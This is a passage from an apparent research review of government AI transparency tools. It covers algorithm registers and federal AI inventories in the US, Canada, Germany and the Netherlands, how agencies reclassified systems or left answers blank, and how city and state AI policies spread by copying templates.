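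Das and Guha treat the timing test as exploratory and do not take similar schemas as proof of borrowing. Their results do support the conclusion that national registers have not settled on a common design. The idea of a register can spread while each government decides for itself what to put in it, much as Radaelli found when regulatory impact assessment spread across Europe.

### Different lists of the same government

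Registers also differ in which systems they include. Das and Guha looked for systems that appeared both in a country's own register and in an international collection. Britain's register had 133 records and the British part of Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection, had 135, but Das and Guha could confirm only six systems in both. Norway had the greatest overlap, with 48 shared systems. The Netherlands had nine, although its national register had 1,507 records and the European collection had 168 Dutch ones.

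They probably missed some matches because the two sources used different names or languages for the same system, but the gap is so wide that this is unlikely to explain all of it. The sources also had different purposes. British departments report tools that affect or deal with the public, while the European collection is meant to find interesting uses of new technology. As a result, 41 percent of the European collection's systems were pilots, whereas 91 percent of the systems in the Dutch register were in operation. In Colombia's register, 66 percent were still in development.

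Das and Guha recommend that all registers share a small core, including an identifier, the responsible organisation, the stage of development and the date of the last update, with optional modules on subjects such as risk and appeals. This would make systems easier to trace across sources without forcing every government to use the same form. But the optional modules would contain the information that most registers already leave out.

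### Most governments still have no public register

Few governments have AI registers, although the registers receive a great deal of attention. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* reports on a survey of 36 member countries covering the period up to the end of 2024. In 35 of them, the government used AI in at least one area of its work. The survey distinguished between a central repository of AI uses, which may be only for officials, and an open register that anyone can read.

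| | Countries out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge the importance of algorithmic transparency | 21 |
| Have a transparency law or standard | 11 |
| Have an open register | 6 |
| Have a repository to which agencies must contribute | 3 |
| Have a repository to which agencies may contribute | 10 |

The three countries with mandatory repositories were Australia, Canada and Estonia. Canada, Estonia, France, Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were the six with open registers, and all six also had a transparency law or standard. The number of countries with either a standard or an open register has grown slowly, from 7 of 33 in 2023 to 11 of 36 in the next survey.

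The survey's figures are incomplete because Germany and the United States did not take part, and the United States has the most registers and a government-wide duty to publish them. The categories are also hard to apply. Britain is not among the three countries with a mandatory repository, even though its standard became compulsory for departments in 2024. Canada counts as having an open register, although it did not release its federal AI register until November 2025. The survey may have counted the impact assessments that Canadian departments publish. But even if several countries belong in a different row, most of these governments use AI without publishing a list of where they use it.

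## What do the entries in the registers tell a reader?

A government's published list of AI systems is only as useful as what officials write in it. The US federal inventories are a good test of this because agencies have described many of the same systems several times. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das and colleagues compare the releases for 2023, 2024 and 2025. A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped and written over, leaving traces of the earlier text. The term fits because OMB publishes each year's answers in a new file without marking what has changed since the previous one.

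### Following a system from year to year

The inventory grew about fivefold in two years, while OMB first expanded and then cut the list of questions.

| Release | Entries | Fields per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 |

The researchers had to work out which entries described the same system before they could compare an agency's answers over time. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, 704 entries in the 2025 file also lacked them, and agencies often renamed their systems. The researchers first matched entries whose titles were identical, or where one long title began with the other. For the remaining entries, a program scored every possible pair within an agency, weighting similarity between titles at 72 percent, descriptions at 20 percent, and bureau names at 8 percent. The program proposed the best one-to-one pairs, and the first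 author reviewed those above a threshold. The author accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same system, but rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool".

This procedure linked 1,332 entries from 2024 to entries from 2025, all but 170 of them by simple title rules. The other 801 entries from 2024 may describe systems that agencies abandoned, merged or renamed, and the files don't show which. Das and colleagues could follow only 150 systems through all three releases. The matches are probably correct, but systems that kept their names may also have kept more of their descriptions. The comparison could therefore understate how much the inventory changed.

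### Questions that came and went

The study groups the changes under three mechanisms, which it calls redrawing, gating and overwriting. Redrawing means OMB changed the questions. In 2024 it asked whether documentation on a system was available for review within the agency. Only 17.2 percent of entries reported complete documentation, and 16.3 percent reported none. It also asked whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, and more than 60 percent of responses answered "no". OMB dropped both questions in 2025, so a reader of the latest file cannot tell whether the documentation improved or whether a person still checks the output.

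Some of the changes helped. OMB added a question on whether an agency had trained the people who operate a high-impact system. It also reworded the question on who had developed each system, and blank answers fell from about one in five to under 3 percent. In 2023, agencies described the type of AI in their own words, and 44.4 percent of entries named one. In 2025, agencies had to choose from a fixed list, and the share rose to 99.3 percent. But a specialist learns less from a list option such as "computer vision" than from the name of a particular method.

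Everyday commercial AI moved to a separate file, in which each agency states whether it uses such products for 20 common tasks. In 2025, 86.7 percent of agencies reported using them to summarise long reports, up from 39.0 percent a year earlier. The new format probably explains part of this increase, since ticking one box takes less work than writing an entry for every use. It also saves agencies from describing the same office assistant hundreds of times. However, although 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, the file doesn't show what data their staff give it or who checks the results. The same box covers a caseworker summarising a claimant's medical history and a press officer summarising a speech.

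### Leaving the top category

Gating means that an agency's classification of a system determines which questions the agency must answer about it. In 2024 agencies stated whether a system affected rights or safety, and in 2025 OMB merged the two into one "high-impact" category covering the same kinds of effects. Agencies had to answer questions about testing, monitoring, training and appeals only for deployed high-impact systems. They could put a system in a middle category if OMB presumed that kind of system to be high-impact but the agency had decided that this one was not. Agencies had to justify this choice in writing, but did not have to justify choosing the lowest category, "not high-impact".

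Among the linked entries, 272 described systems that agencies had classified as affecting rights or safety in 2024. A year later, 228 of them were classified as high-impact, 16 were in the middle category and 28 were in the lowest. So 44 systems, about one in six, had left the top category and were no longer subject to its duties. Agencies gave no reason for 18 of the 28 systems that moved to the lowest category, including all of those at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

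Some of these moves may have corrected earlier mistakes. Agencies also moved 13 systems the other way, from neither rights- nor safety-impacting to high-impact. But without a stated reason, a reader cannot tell whether an agency reclassified a system to correct a mistake or to avoid the requirements. The hypothetical benefits agency could argue that its fraud score is not a "principal basis" for any decision because an investigator always makes the final one. Its answers on monitoring and appeals would then disappear from the inventory, even though the agency still stopped payment on every claim that scored above 80.

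Similar systems were also classified differently. Two 2025 entries named PATTERN described scores for a person's risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classified its entry as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. The two offices may use the scores differently, which would justify the different classifications, but neither entry explains them.

### One sentence for 32 systems

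Of the 110 entries in the middle category in 2025, 109 had a justification. Das and colleagues compared the wording, ignoring differences in characters and spacing, and found only 69 distinct texts. All 32 entries from the Department of Justice used the same sentence, which states that the system produces no output that serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with significant effects on the people or bodies OMB lists. The sentence restates OMB's definition of high-impact AI in negative form.

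Most of the repetition in these figures comes from the Department of Justice, not from agencies across the government. The 77 justifications from other agencies include at least 68 distinct texts.

Officials could have examined each system separately and then recorded the result in an approved sentence, which would explain the department's 32 identical sentences. Every system had to pass the same legal test, and lawyers have good reason to state a legal conclusion in the same words each time, since a reader might otherwise look for meaning in the differences. The department also classified other systems as high-impact, so it was not exempting everything.

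LexisNexis Accurint, a tool for searching records, makes this explanation less convincing. The department described the tool's outputs identically in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it classified the tool as affecting people's rights and left the question about an impact assessment blank. In 2025 it moved the tool to the middle category with the standard sentence, and the question no longer applied. The definition had barely changed, so either the first classification was wrong, the second one is, or staff had begun to use the tool differently. The department could have clarified which by writing a sentence about Accurint itself.

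The legal test also depends on how people use an output. If an investigator treats a search result as one lead among many, it may not be a principal basis for anything, but if an office opens a case on every match, it probably is. An individual assessment should therefore have produced at least one fact about how the output is used, but the standard sentence contains none. Das and colleagues reasonably conclude only that many agencies may have assessed broad types of use instead of individual systems. The inventory shows that the department did not publish individual reasons, but only its internal files could show whether it had any.

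A second piece of repeated text is harder to excuse. For many of its high-impact systems, the department gave the same answer to every question on safeguards, which was that the person responsible had relied on the department's AI governance practices to evaluate impacts and risks. The questions covered different subjects, so a single legal test cannot explain the repetition.

Entries with original wording do not necessarily reflect an individual assessment either. In several entries, the Department of Energy justified the middle category by stating that the system was still in development and that nobody had determined its impact yet, which is a reason to postpone the classification. Customs and Border Protection wrote that facial matching at airline check-in was optional for travellers, which is at least a factual claim about the system that a passenger could dispute.

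The Department of Homeland Security often combined a specific detail with the legal formula. It listed 46 of its active systems in the middle category in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) extract information from records such as warrants. The department justified the classification by saying that the tool only produces addresses in a standard format, and that these are not a principal basis for decisions. A reader learns more from this than from the Justice Department's sentence. But officers who want to detain someone need to know where to go, and the entry does not explain how much they rely on the tool to find out.

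### Answers that agencies replaced

Overwriting, the third mechanism, means an agency changed its answer to a question that stayed much the same. To measure this fairly, the researchers compared only entries for which agencies had to answer the question in both 2024 and 2025. The table shows three of the questions. An entry "gained" an answer if the field was blank in 2024 and filled in 2025, and "lost" one if the reverse was true.

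| Question | Entries compared | Gained an answer | Gains from Justice | Lost an answer | Losses from Veterans Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data does the system use? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
| Does it use personal information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Does it have security authorisation? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

On a fourth question, about how the agency obtained the system, one agency accounted for 89 percent of the new answers and another for 84 percent of those that disappeared. Such uniform changes probably come from the office that compiles an agency's entries, since hundreds of separate teams are unlikely to stop answering the same question in the same year. A government-wide count of blank fields could therefore rise or fall because of one office's decision.

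Some of the lost answers were useful. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score in detail, and reported that the model used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left the questions on data, demographic variables and personal information blank. The inventory does not indicate that the model had changed. A patient's lawyer who read only the latest file would not learn that race might affect the score.

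Other answers remained but changed. ICE used a model called Hurricane Score to rate, from one to five, how likely immigrants living in the community were to evade the authorities. In 2024 ICE named false positives and bias as sources of error and reported a process for contesting a result. In 2025 it mentioned only false positives, no longer listed country of origin among the model's demographic variables, and reported that the law precluded an appeal. If ICE did remove country of origin from the model, lawyers would want to know when, and whether the earlier scores still counted.

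Some missing answers were only late. In 2025, 102 deployed high-impact entries had no answer to the question about potential impacts, and 94 of these came from Veterans Affairs. After an April 2026 deadline for meeting OMB's minimum practices, the department supplied most of its missing answers on risk management and moved the remaining systems to categories that did not require answers. A reader of the consolidated file cannot tell a late answer from a refusal. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, a log of changes, a reason for every reclassification and separate labels for different kinds of missing answers. They also want agencies to mark any statement that several entries share, so that a reader of the Accurint entry, for example, would know that its justification was not written for Accurint.

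### What Canada's register leaves out

Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, so nobody can yet compare releases. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das and colleagues read all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. They looked for information on the technology, the organisation around it, and the judgement staff exercise when they use it.

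The entries were most informative about the technology. Of the systems listed, 44 percent were in development and 39 percent in production. Departments built 43.3 percent themselves, and Microsoft supplied 46 systems, more than any other vendor. About 86 percent were for government employees. However, 24.4 percent of the entries did not specify what data the system used, and few explained how departments trained staff to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes.

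Entries treated uncertainty in three ways. Some described a system as a pilot or an experiment, which warns the reader that it may not work. Others emphasised accuracy and reliability, even for error-prone tasks such as checking identity documents. A third group mentioned no risks or limitations.

Missing detail in an entry matters most where staff act on a system's warnings. The Canada Border Services Agency uses a tool called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, the most of any system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review a flag. A traveller cannot tell from it whether an officer may ignore the flag or has to order a search.

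Much of this gap comes from the government's form, which has fields for the system's purpose, users, status, capabilities, data, results and developer, but none specifically for training or human review. The impact assessments that the Canadian directive requires might contain the missing facts, but they are scarce. Das and colleagues cite an earlier study of 303 automated tools that found public government assessments for only 4 percent of them.

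Some systems are also hard to find. A lawyer whose client had received a generic refusal would find nothing by searching the register for "Chinook", the Excel-based tool that immigration lawyers have criticised. The immigration department may have listed it under another name, or may not consider it AI.

An important limit of both the American and Canadian studies is that the researchers read documents but did not observe offices. In the American inventory, only 18.1 percent of deployed high-impact systems had an entry reporting established training for operators. Some agencies may train their staff well without reporting it, while some that reported training may offer only a short video. The studies are therefore weak evidence of how carefully officials use the systems, though they are good evidence of what an outsider can learn from the entries.

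### Empty fields in Germany

Germany has no national register, but several websites list AI projects. In *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) turned a proposal for a national register into checklists and applied them to two of these websites, using only what any visitor could see.

One of the websites, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), covers the federal administration. In May 2026 it described 115 active systems and 205 more that agencies were planning or phasing out. It had fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no explanation. Agencies had filled in the fields on fundamental rights inconsistently. Visitors could comment on the website as a whole, but not on individual entries. The researchers found no published rules on when agencies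 had to update their entries, so a reader could not tell whether an old description was still accurate.

The other website, Plattform Lernende Systeme, had no fields for either kind of assessment. This is less surprising because the site mainly promotes research and industry, and most of its 1,305 projects have little to do with government decisions.

A website can score low on these checklists and still serve its own purpose. The marketplace is meant partly to help agencies find and reuse each other's systems, and for that a name, a description and a contact may be enough. The checklists also give every item equal weight, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing rights assessment. The empty assessment fields are stronger evidence than the scores, because the form's designers evidently expected some agencies to have answers. But the blanks are still ambiguous, because the law does not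 require a data protection assessment for every system. An agency could have removed the doubt by writing "not required" and a short reason.

### What users learned from Dutch entries

Dutch researchers have also asked potential users about the registers. In *Algorithm Registers* (2025), Nieuwenhuizen concludes that the registers are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency, but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public organisations. According to Peljto and colleagues, oversight authorities and civil society watchdogs found the published information of limited use, and only 5 percent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. But registering a system made civil servants consider whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. An entry could therefore do some good even if nobody outside the organisation reads it, provided its author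 had to find out the answers to these questions.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, examined one entry closely. The entry described Avola, a tool that applies written welfare rules to an applicant's data and advises a caseworker on whether the applicant is eligible. The eight participants were four municipal employees, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office, which mediates between residents and the city, and two advisers from civil society groups. In workshops, six of them added to a map of the system that the study's team had drawn largely from the register.

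Readers could learn from the entry what data Avola used, which laws it applied, that a caseworker made the final decision, and how to complain or request documents. The only information about the two impact assessments was that the city had carried them out. The civil society advisers wanted to know who had taken part, when, and whether the assessments still applied to the current version of the software. They also noted that the entry could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. For example, a caseworker who disagrees with Avola might have to write a justification under time pressure, in which case the caseworker's final say would protect applicants less than it appears to.

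The ombudsman's staff, by contrast, were more interested in how the system affected the applicant than in how it worked, and one thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". One entry may not satisfy both groups. De Troya and colleagues report that Rotterdam's audit office found it unclear whom the city's register was supposed to inform.

With so few participants and only one entry, the study cannot show how common these problems are. The researchers also gave participants a worksheet that encouraged them to look for gaps, which usually leads people to find some. Still, most of their questions were ones a claimant's adviser would need to ask. The Dutch interior ministry is aiming for 1,600 published descriptions in 2026 while also improving their quality, according to NL Digital Government. Progress on quality will be harder to measure.

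### Thin entries as a starting point

Defenders of registers can reply that an entry is useful even if it leaves questions unanswered. If it names the system, the office that uses it and the company that sells it, a journalist knows which contract to ask for, a lawyer which assessment to request, and an auditor which system to inspect. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* defends the Homeland Security inventories as "valuable transparency" despite their gaps. Short entries can also be deliberate. The Dutch regulator ACM told NL Digital Government that it describes some algorithms only in broad terms because full details could undermine its oversight work.

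The clearest documented case concerns Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE and Customs and Border Protection use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. The news site 404 Media revealed the app. Nobody outside knew for certain whose technology it used until the January 2026 inventory named the Japanese company NEC, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. The entry also gave reporters grounds to question the department, because ICE had been using the app since May 2025 but had not finished its impact assessment or set up a way to appeal, FedScoop reported.

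However, Homeland Security was late to list Mobile Fortify. The app first appeared in the inventory in January, although the department had updated the list in July 2025, two months after the agencies began using the app. Journalists discovered the system, and the register then helped them learn more about it. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* also combined press reporting with the register. It used the app's two entries to work out that Customs and Border Protection operates the system and ICE has access to it, and it cited a press report that the app had misidentified the same woman twice.

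Lawyers have used the inventories to see how much AI the department has. Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, went through one and found almost 200 uses, a number the public had not known before December 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis*. The group has also sued for records on ELITE, as 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* reports. Defenders of thin entries have this kind of follow-up in mind, but it is not clear that the inventory prompted the lawsuit. The group already monitored the department's AI and might have found the tool anyway.

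Auditors have also tested whether the lists are reliable. In 2023 the GAO reviewed 20 agencies' inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15, a result that Das and colleagues cite. An auditor would need to know whether a list is reliable before using it to choose systems for inspection.

Outsiders learned most by comparing versions. Homeland Security published a revised inventory in July 2026, and policy analysts at the Center for Democracy & Technology checked it against the January one. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes what had changed:

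- Customs and Border Protection had moved an identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact category, given no reason and deleted its earlier answers on risk.
- ICE had reclassified a licence plate reader as a pilot and removed every answer on safeguards, all of which had previously been "in progress".
- ICE now reported that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

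One of the analysts praised the entry on the translation tool, which named the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. The entries on the identity tool and the licence plate reader were much less informative. The analysts could see what the agencies had deleted from these two entries only because they had the January version, and they could not find out why. The department did not respond to FedScoop before publication.

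It is harder to show that listing a system in a public inventory changed what an agency did. ICE retired Hurricane Score in the same update, after more than seven years of use. Critics had objected to the model, and ICE may have retired it for that reason, but an expert whom FedScoop interviewed guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended.

The defence also depends on there being a better document for outsiders to request. In the Dutch welfare case, the city let de Troya and colleagues read the rights assessment behind the entry. They found no evidence of rights violations. But in the section of the form on how the city measured Avola's errors, officials had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. A claimant's lawyer who learned of the assessment from the register and obtained a copy would still not have found out how often the tool was wrong.

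## Do the controls spread by imitation, by pressure or because they fit?

It is hard to tell from a finished form, contract or policy why a government adopted it. The evidence is unusually clear for Uruguay's questionnaire and Amsterdam's clauses. For most controls, researchers have to combine several kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead on its own.

### Evidence that would decide the question

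The most direct evidence of borrowing is an acknowledgement of sources. The City and County of San Francisco's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2023) lists the guidance that officials had reviewed, which came from Boston, San José, the United Kingdom, the White House science office and California's governor. Such a list does not show what a city took from each source, and many officials borrow without giving credit.

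Shared wording can reveal uncredited copying, and dates can show which government wrote first. But both governments may have copied a third document. Researchers also need to know whether the adopter had the problem the control addresses, and what it changed. If a benefits agency replaced a borrowed question about border checks with one about single parents, its staff must have considered whether the form suited their work. An agency that changed only the name on the cover might still have a suitable form if its systems resemble those the form was written for.

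Das and Guha set a stricter standard for identifying how a policy spread. They want evidence of a relationship between the adopters, such as technical assistance, membership of the same professional network, or a record of why officials chose a design. By this standard, one email in which an official asks a colleague abroad for a form is stronger evidence than a dozen matching fields.

### How researchers measure borrowed text

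The simplest method counts the ten-word phrases that two documents share. These phrases overlap, so a copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them, and a high count can come from a small amount of text. Alignment programs find long similar stretches even if a few words are changed or missing. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, used an algorithm that finds similar sequences to compare bills in American state legislatures, because comparing so many by hand would have cost too much.

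Both methods can miss passages that someone has thoroughly reworded. To find these, researchers use a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers and then calculate how close the lists are. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is near 1 for sentences that mean almost the same thing.

The main error is to mistake common legal language for borrowing between public bodies. Many American cities take their definition of AI word for word from a federal statute, which describes a "machine-based system" that works towards goals set by people and produces forecasts, advice or decisions. The full definition has nearly 60 words, so two cities that each took it from the statute would share almost 50 ten-word phrases without having read each other's policies.

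Researchers can remove quoted statutory text before they count, or give less weight to phrases that appear in many documents. The second method also makes the borrowing they want to find harder to detect, because the text of a popular template appears in many documents too.

Chatbots can also make cities' policies look copied from each other when they weren't. *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), a post on the University of North Carolina's local government blog, Coates' Canons, describes asking ChatGPT for a city AI policy. The result had 28 sections, with decisions already made about what to prohibit. Two cities that made the same request might get similar policies without knowing it.

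### What American cities borrowed

In 2025 the Center for Democracy & Technology reviewed public AI policies from 21 American cities and counties and found that they had developed these largely by borrowing language and content from other governments and organisations (Route Fifty, *How local governments are keeping AI under control*, 2025). The Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government* lists this borrowing among five trends, along with attention to existing law, risks, transparency and human oversight.

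The sample of 21 governments is small and probably includes the most active ones. Route Fifty's *How local governments can prioritize responsible AI adoption* (2025) reported that only these 21, out of roughly 22,000 cities and counties, had public policies. This is probably an undercount. SPUR (2024), a California urban policy organisation, reported that more than 100 agencies had adopted or were adopting the GovAI Coalition's materials by November 2024. In a survey by ICMA, the association of city managers, 33 percent of respondents had a defined AI policy or framework and another 30 percent were developing one.

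The GovAI Coalition's *AI Policy Template* (2025) matters because an agency that adopts it unchanged also commits itself to other controls. The agency must review the risks of its AI systems, get a FactSheet from vendors and attach an addendum to contracts. The template also lists banned uses, most of them in the same square brackets that show an agency where to insert its own name.

Culver City and Santa Cruz, both in California, reused most of the template's opening list of eight objectives, with little rewording. Culver City kept the objective about "sunset" procedures for retiring systems that no longer meet the city's needs. Santa Cruz's *Artificial Intelligence Appropriate Use Policy* omits that objective and the one on legitimate uses of AI. It lists the other six as the objectives of "the AI Policy", which is the template's title rather than its own. Santa Cruz does not credit the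 Coalition, so a researcher who relied on acknowledgements would miss this case.

The City of San José's *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* (2024) is also very close to the template, but San José founded the Coalition, so its staff may well have helped to write both. A program that compared only the texts could not tell shared authorship from one city copying another.

### A borrowed passage in two cities

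Boston and Long Beach, California, provide a better example, because the passage they share has no basis in law. Boston told its employees that generative AI is a tool and that they are responsible for the outcomes of their tools. It added that if autocorrect changed a word and with it the meaning of a sentence, they would still be responsible for the text. The same three sentences appear in Long Beach's *Generative AI Guidance*, and the only difference is a comma in place of a dash.

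Making staff responsible for their use of AI is a common rule, found in 14 of the 21 local policies in the 2025 review. Two cities could easily have adopted it independently, but they are very unlikely to have independently illustrated it with autocorrect in the same words. That passage contains only 27 shared ten-word phrases, about half as many as the statutory definition of AI. Ranking passages by shared phrases alone would therefore put the definition, a coincidental match, above the autocorrect example, which was very likely borrowed.

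Boston probably wrote the passage first, because San Francisco had reviewed Boston's guidance by the end of 2023 and Long Beach published its first version in January 2024. Long Beach credits San José for a risk framework but does not credit Boston. According to Long Beach's change log, staff deleted a section called "History" in November 2025, and that section may have credited Boston.

Long Beach also added rules of its own. It banned the chatbot DeepSeek and 17 AI meeting assistants by name, and gave staff a polite sentence for asking outsiders to switch such assistants off. It allows transcription in Microsoft Teams but warns that the transcripts are subject to public records requests. These rules depend on the software the city has bought and on California law, so they are good evidence that the city adopted them because they fit. But even a local rule may include copied text. Long Beach's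 list names Read AI twice, and the second mention is in an alphabetical run of names that staff may have taken from elsewhere.

### What happened to the template's bans

One of the template's bans has a flaw that some cities kept. It prohibits fully automated decisions "that do not require any meaningful human oversight" but substantially affect people. Read literally, this covers only decisions that nobody has to oversee. The hypothetical benefits agency could argue that the ban does not apply because its rules require an investigator to look at every claim the system flags, even if the investigators approve each result without reading the file. San José's version bans decisions made "with no meaningful human oversight", so a critic could ask what the investigators actually do.

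Santa Cruz and Nashville both kept the template's wording. *How U.S. Cities Are Governing AI* (Liu, 2026) includes Nashville's policy among the 24 documents it reviews from major cities. Santa Cruz also made some deliberate changes. It added rules against using AI for hiring or discipline without further checks, and against entering anything except public data. It also moved facial recognition and emotion recognition into a list of systems that "might be deemed unauthorized", so employees can no longer tell whether those uses are banned.

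Only seven of Liu's 24 documents name prohibited uses, so cities have not all taken the same parts of the template. Their wording on transparency, however, points to a shared source. Liu contrasts the emphasis in Spokane, Washington State, on making systems understandable and documented with San José's emphasis on telling the public about them. The two sentences Liu quotes appear side by side in the Coalition's template, and San José's policy contains both. If Spokane left out the sentence about telling the public, it dropped the commitment that matters most to residents.

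Dripping Springs, a small city in Texas, acknowledges that it followed the Coalition's model. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) rewrites much of the template in plainer language and adds a list of permitted tools, a ban on DeepSeek and a long approval form. It also defines "cognitive behavioral manipulation", a term that appears in one of the template's bans but in none of the city's. The definition is probably left over from the template.

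American city policies therefore show a lot of imitation, mostly with some adaptation. This fits what officials told Johnson and colleagues about using the Coalition's templates selectively. The studies provide much less evidence about need, because the researchers collected documents only from governments that had them. Tolbert and Zucker could test whether need predicted civil service reform because they also had data on cities that had not adopted it. A similar test for AI controls would require adoption dates and, for both adopters and non-adopters, some measure of how much risky AI each city used beforehand.

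### A test of local need

School guidance provides a partial test. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compared guidance on AI in schools from 35 states and Puerto Rico, and tested whether states with more pupils from a particular group were more likely to mention that group. If states were writing for their own circumstances, rural states should have written more about rural schools.

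States where a group was larger were generally no more likely to mention it. The median rural population was 16.6 percent in states that mentioned rural or underserved learners and 28.1 percent in states that did not, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. States with more English learners or pupils with disabilities did not mention those groups significantly more often. Native American communities were the exception. The median Native share of enrolment was 10.3 percent in the five states that mentioned them and 0.4 percent in the rest. School spending, broadband access and the party balance in the legislature did not predict a state's priorities.

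The study covered only 36 documents, so it could easily miss moderate effects, and a state can care about rural pupils without mentioning them. The results are still evidence against fit as the main explanation for what states wrote.

Shared sources explain more of the similarity between the documents. Twenty-eight of the 36 cite TeachAI, a nonprofit that publishes model guidance for schools. Wyoming copied TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Memon and colleagues compared the state documents with TeachAI's text and found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 sentences with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.

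States borrowed much less from each other, at least openly. They cited each other's work 61 times but acknowledged taking something specific only eight times, as when North Dakota used North Carolina's plan for putting AI guidance into practice. The other citations only pointed readers to the document. Publishing early did not guarantee influence. California was the second state to publish, in September 2023, but only four others cite it, far fewer than cite Oregon, North Carolina or Washington. States in the same region were no more likely to share sources than states far apart. A national organisation with a ready-made text seems to have influenced states more than their neighbours did.

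### Where a law or central order requires the control

When governments obey the same rule, similarities between their controls are almost no evidence of imitation. Nearly all the school documents cover data privacy, and 29 of them cite the same federal law on pupils' records. Dripping Springs copied its definition of a "heightened-scrutiny" system from the Texas Government Code. Other Texas cities that do the same will have an identical definition even if their officials have never spoken to each other.

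Pressure can determine whether a government has a control without determining how officials complete it. To look for imitation in such cases, researchers should compare only what officials wrote, leaving out the questions and any statutory language. They should also separate copying within an agency from copying between agencies. In the US federal inventory, the Justice Department repeated its own standard sentence, but other agencies mostly wrote different justifications, so there is little sign that agencies copied each other's answers.

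A larger test will be possible in EU countries once public bodies there have to submit rights assessments on a common template. The forms will be identical by design, but if two agencies with different claimants gave the same description of who was likely to be affected, that would suggest copying. The copying might be legal, because the AI Act allows reuse in similar cases, so researchers would have to check whether the cases were similar.

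### A verdict on each control

Impact assessments spread mainly through pressure within the United States and the EU, and through imitation in the one well-documented case of spread across borders. Confidence in both conclusions is high. Uruguay adopted Canada's questionnaire before there were results to learn from, and kept a phrase that made sense only in Canada. However, it also removed the scoring and suggested a meeting, so it adapted the questionnaire more than pure imitation would predict. The Dutch assessment has no known foreign model, and its discussion of rights suits European law, so fit most likely explains its original design. The evidence that other governments more widely modelled their assessments on Canada's is weak.

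The European Commission's drafters almost certainly borrowed their procurement clauses directly from Amsterdam, since they acknowledged doing so. The reasons for the spread were more mixed. Amsterdam wrote the clauses to fit a need of its own, solving a problem with trade secrets. The Commission's drafters imitated this prominent example, then rewrote the right to an explanation to follow EU law. No law makes a buyer use the clauses, so pressure cannot directly explain their adoption in contracts. We can have little confidence in any conclusion about individual buyers, because hardly any signed contracts are available to show which buyers use the clauses, what they changed or whether they had the riskiest systems.

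Pressure best explains the registers in the United States and France, where a presidential order and a law required disclosure. In Britain, pressure explains the completed records better than it explains the original template, which officials designed before anyone had to use it. European cities' imitation of Amsterdam and Helsinki is well documented, and they also learned something from the two cities' experience. Confidence in these conclusions is fairly high, but confidence that national governments did not copy a common design is only moderate, because the comparison of their registers' fields could have missed some borrowing. Fit explains the registers' contents poorly, because almost none has a field for appeals, even though people everywhere may need to challenge a decision.

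### The case for copying

Copying can still be a reasonable choice. A good AI policy needs legal and technical knowledge that a small government may have to buy. With a template, its staff can spend their time on the few questions that depend on local law and systems. The Coalition began with about 50 agencies asking many of the same questions about the same products, and its organisers told SPUR that dividing up the drafting was one of its two main benefits. Coates' Canons also recommends templates as a starting point, although it warns that many local policies share terms that seem "impractical, illogical, or unnecessary".

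The other benefit was that cities could press vendors for answers as a group. San José had found vendors reluctant to answer questions about privacy and their use of data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. A company can ignore one city more easily than several hundred. Shared forms should also lower suppliers' costs. A vendor bidding in 30 cities could complete one FactSheet instead of 30 questionnaires, which could determine whether a small company bids at all.

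Common wording should also make it easier to compare products and agencies. If every city asks for the rate of false alarms in the same way, a buyer can use the answers to choose between two fraud scores, and an auditor can see which agency has the worse one. A common form also makes corrections easier to spread. New users of the Coalition's template may inherit its flawed wording on automated decisions until the Coalition corrects it. If the Coalition adopted San José's wording, each agency that uses the template could fix the flaw by replacing one line.

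The evidence for these benefits is mostly testimony from people who organise the sharing. To test whether copying saves work, researchers could compare small cities that used the template with similar ones that wrote their own policies or had none. They would record how many hours each city spent on drafting, and whether the cities that saved time reviewed more systems. For suppliers, they could check whether shared forms led to more bids, fewer refusals to answer or lower prices. Because cities that join a coalition may already be keener on AI controls than others, researchers would do best to follow the same cities before and after they adopt the forms.

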